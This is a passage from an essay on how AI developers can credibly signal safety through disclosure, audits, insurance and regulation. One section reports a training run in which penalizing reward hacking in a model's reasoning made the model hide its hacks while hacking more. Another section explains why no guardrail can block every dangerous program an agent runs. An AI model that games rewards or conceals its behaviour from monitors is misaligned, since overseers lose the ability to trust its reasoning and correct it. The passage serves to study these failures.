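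Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that honest disclosure can hurt a company in ways other than helping thieves. A firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue it a list of them, while a firm that says little avoids this. Voluntary disclosure can therefore burden careful developers more than careless ones, when a good signal needs to do the opposite.

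Auditors can examine a company's secrets on its premises and publish only their conclusions, but readers must then trust the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest creating a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. This body would see the evidence that the public can't, as long as it had the right to unredacted reports.

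Audits can also give false assurance when they are narrow and companies advertise the results as general. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by a civil liberties group's method. The claim didn't address complaints about how the company had obtained people's photographs. Official tests can be too narrow as well. For years, the US government's tests of facial recognition didn't compare demographic groups, so they missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. An outside group's audit drew attention to the gap.

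Letting auditors choose what to examine and making them report what they left out would both help with this. Stating an audit's limits may make its result less persuasive, as the warnings about the robo-advisor's certificate perhaps did. That would make the company's marketing harder, but readers who become less confident for this reason are probably closer to the truth.

### What no guardrail can guarantee

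Some limits would remain even with perfect auditors. AI agents can write and run programs, so a company might promise a guardrail that stops the dangerous ones. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous program while letting all other programs through.

An agent might run a harmless program A and, if A ever finishes, run a dangerous program B. Predicting whether the agent will do harm then requires predicting whether A will finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can do this for all programs. Limiting the agent to a list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if one of them can run code, because the agent can pass it the dangerous program as data. The question is answerable in principle for real computers, because they have limited time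 and memory, but working out the answer can take impossibly long. Combining agents that are each safe on their own can also create an unsafe system.

The paper's title is stronger than its proofs support. A guardrail can block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones. Likewise, the proof about certificates shows that any method that never certifies an unsafe agent must fail to certify some safe ones. Those agents' developers would be annoyed, but a regulator could accept that result. Engineers can also restrict a system so that a particular property can be proved, as with the robo-advisor that had to give cautious customers low-risk portfolios.

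The result means that a company cannot truthfully promise a general guardrail that catches everything dangerous and never blocks harmless requests. The company can still report how many of an outside team's attacks its guardrail stopped and how many harmless requests it blocked.

### When the indicator improves but the behavior doesn't

A good measure can stop working once people optimize for it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not used for any released model. The run penalized reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The penalty also applied, by accident, to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

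*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results in which words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed about the same in a similar run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, so applying the penalty to the reasoning probably caused the decline in mentions.

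If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. An auditor who only searched the model's reasoning for mentions of hacking would have reported an improvement. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

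The same could happen with planted errors. If BetterTogether paid its doctors a bonus for each one they caught, the doctors might learn to recognize the outside team's style and check everything else less carefully. Auditors can guard against this by keeping a second measure that nobody is rewarded for improving, such as having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of real plans. If detection of planted errors rises from 15% to 60% while the sample contains as many mistakes as before, the doctors have become better at catching planted errors but not real ones.

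### Relying on people who can judge the evidence

Few patients will compare detection rates and their confidence intervals, and experiments suggest that stronger evidence often persuades the public no more than weaker evidence does. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who write for a group that advocates certification, compare this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims, and sellers have little reason to pay for quality. Someone who can judge quality therefore has to reward it on the public's behalf.

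Investors aren't yet well placed to tie acceptance to verified safeguards. In a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

Insurers have a more direct reason to learn how many errors the doctors catch. Suppose an insurer pays an average of $2,000 for each DocBot error the doctors miss, including the many that never lead to a claim. With 500 errors a year and a detection rate of 15%, its expected payout is $850,000. At a detection rate of 80%, it is $200,000. The insurer could therefore cut the premium by up to $650,000 for a hospital that proved the higher rate. If thorough reviews cost an extra $400,000 a year, BetterTogether would save money with the full discount, even if its patients never noticed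 the reviews. In terms of signaling theory, the insurer would reward the hospital for proving its safeguards work, which the public doesn't do.

But insurers have no financial reason to prevent an unfair decision that nobody can sue over, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe. Some large buyers also have little reason to prevent harm to others. A hospital group that buys DocBot has to answer to its patients, but a police department that buys prediction software isn't the one harmed when the software sends officers to the wrong people. Raji and colleagues note that companies selling such tools naturally put the police first. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits and explicit insurance when they buy frontier AI, which would at least give one very large buyer a rule to follow.

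Regulators are supposed to consider everyone affected. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in other industries and recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical audits that look inside models. Private firms could audit governance and security under public supervision. In a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU, the public bodies might need hundreds of employees. If these bodies can also refuse permission to deploy a system, members of the public, like airline passengers today, don't have to judge the evidence themselves, because a system that fails is not released.

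The public would still have to judge the regulator, and New York City's experience shows that a regulator can miss most of the likely violations in the cases it examines. But a regulator's record is easier to judge than an audit. The regulator could publish how many of the systems it approved later caused serious harm, and how many of its approvals an outside inspector would have refused.
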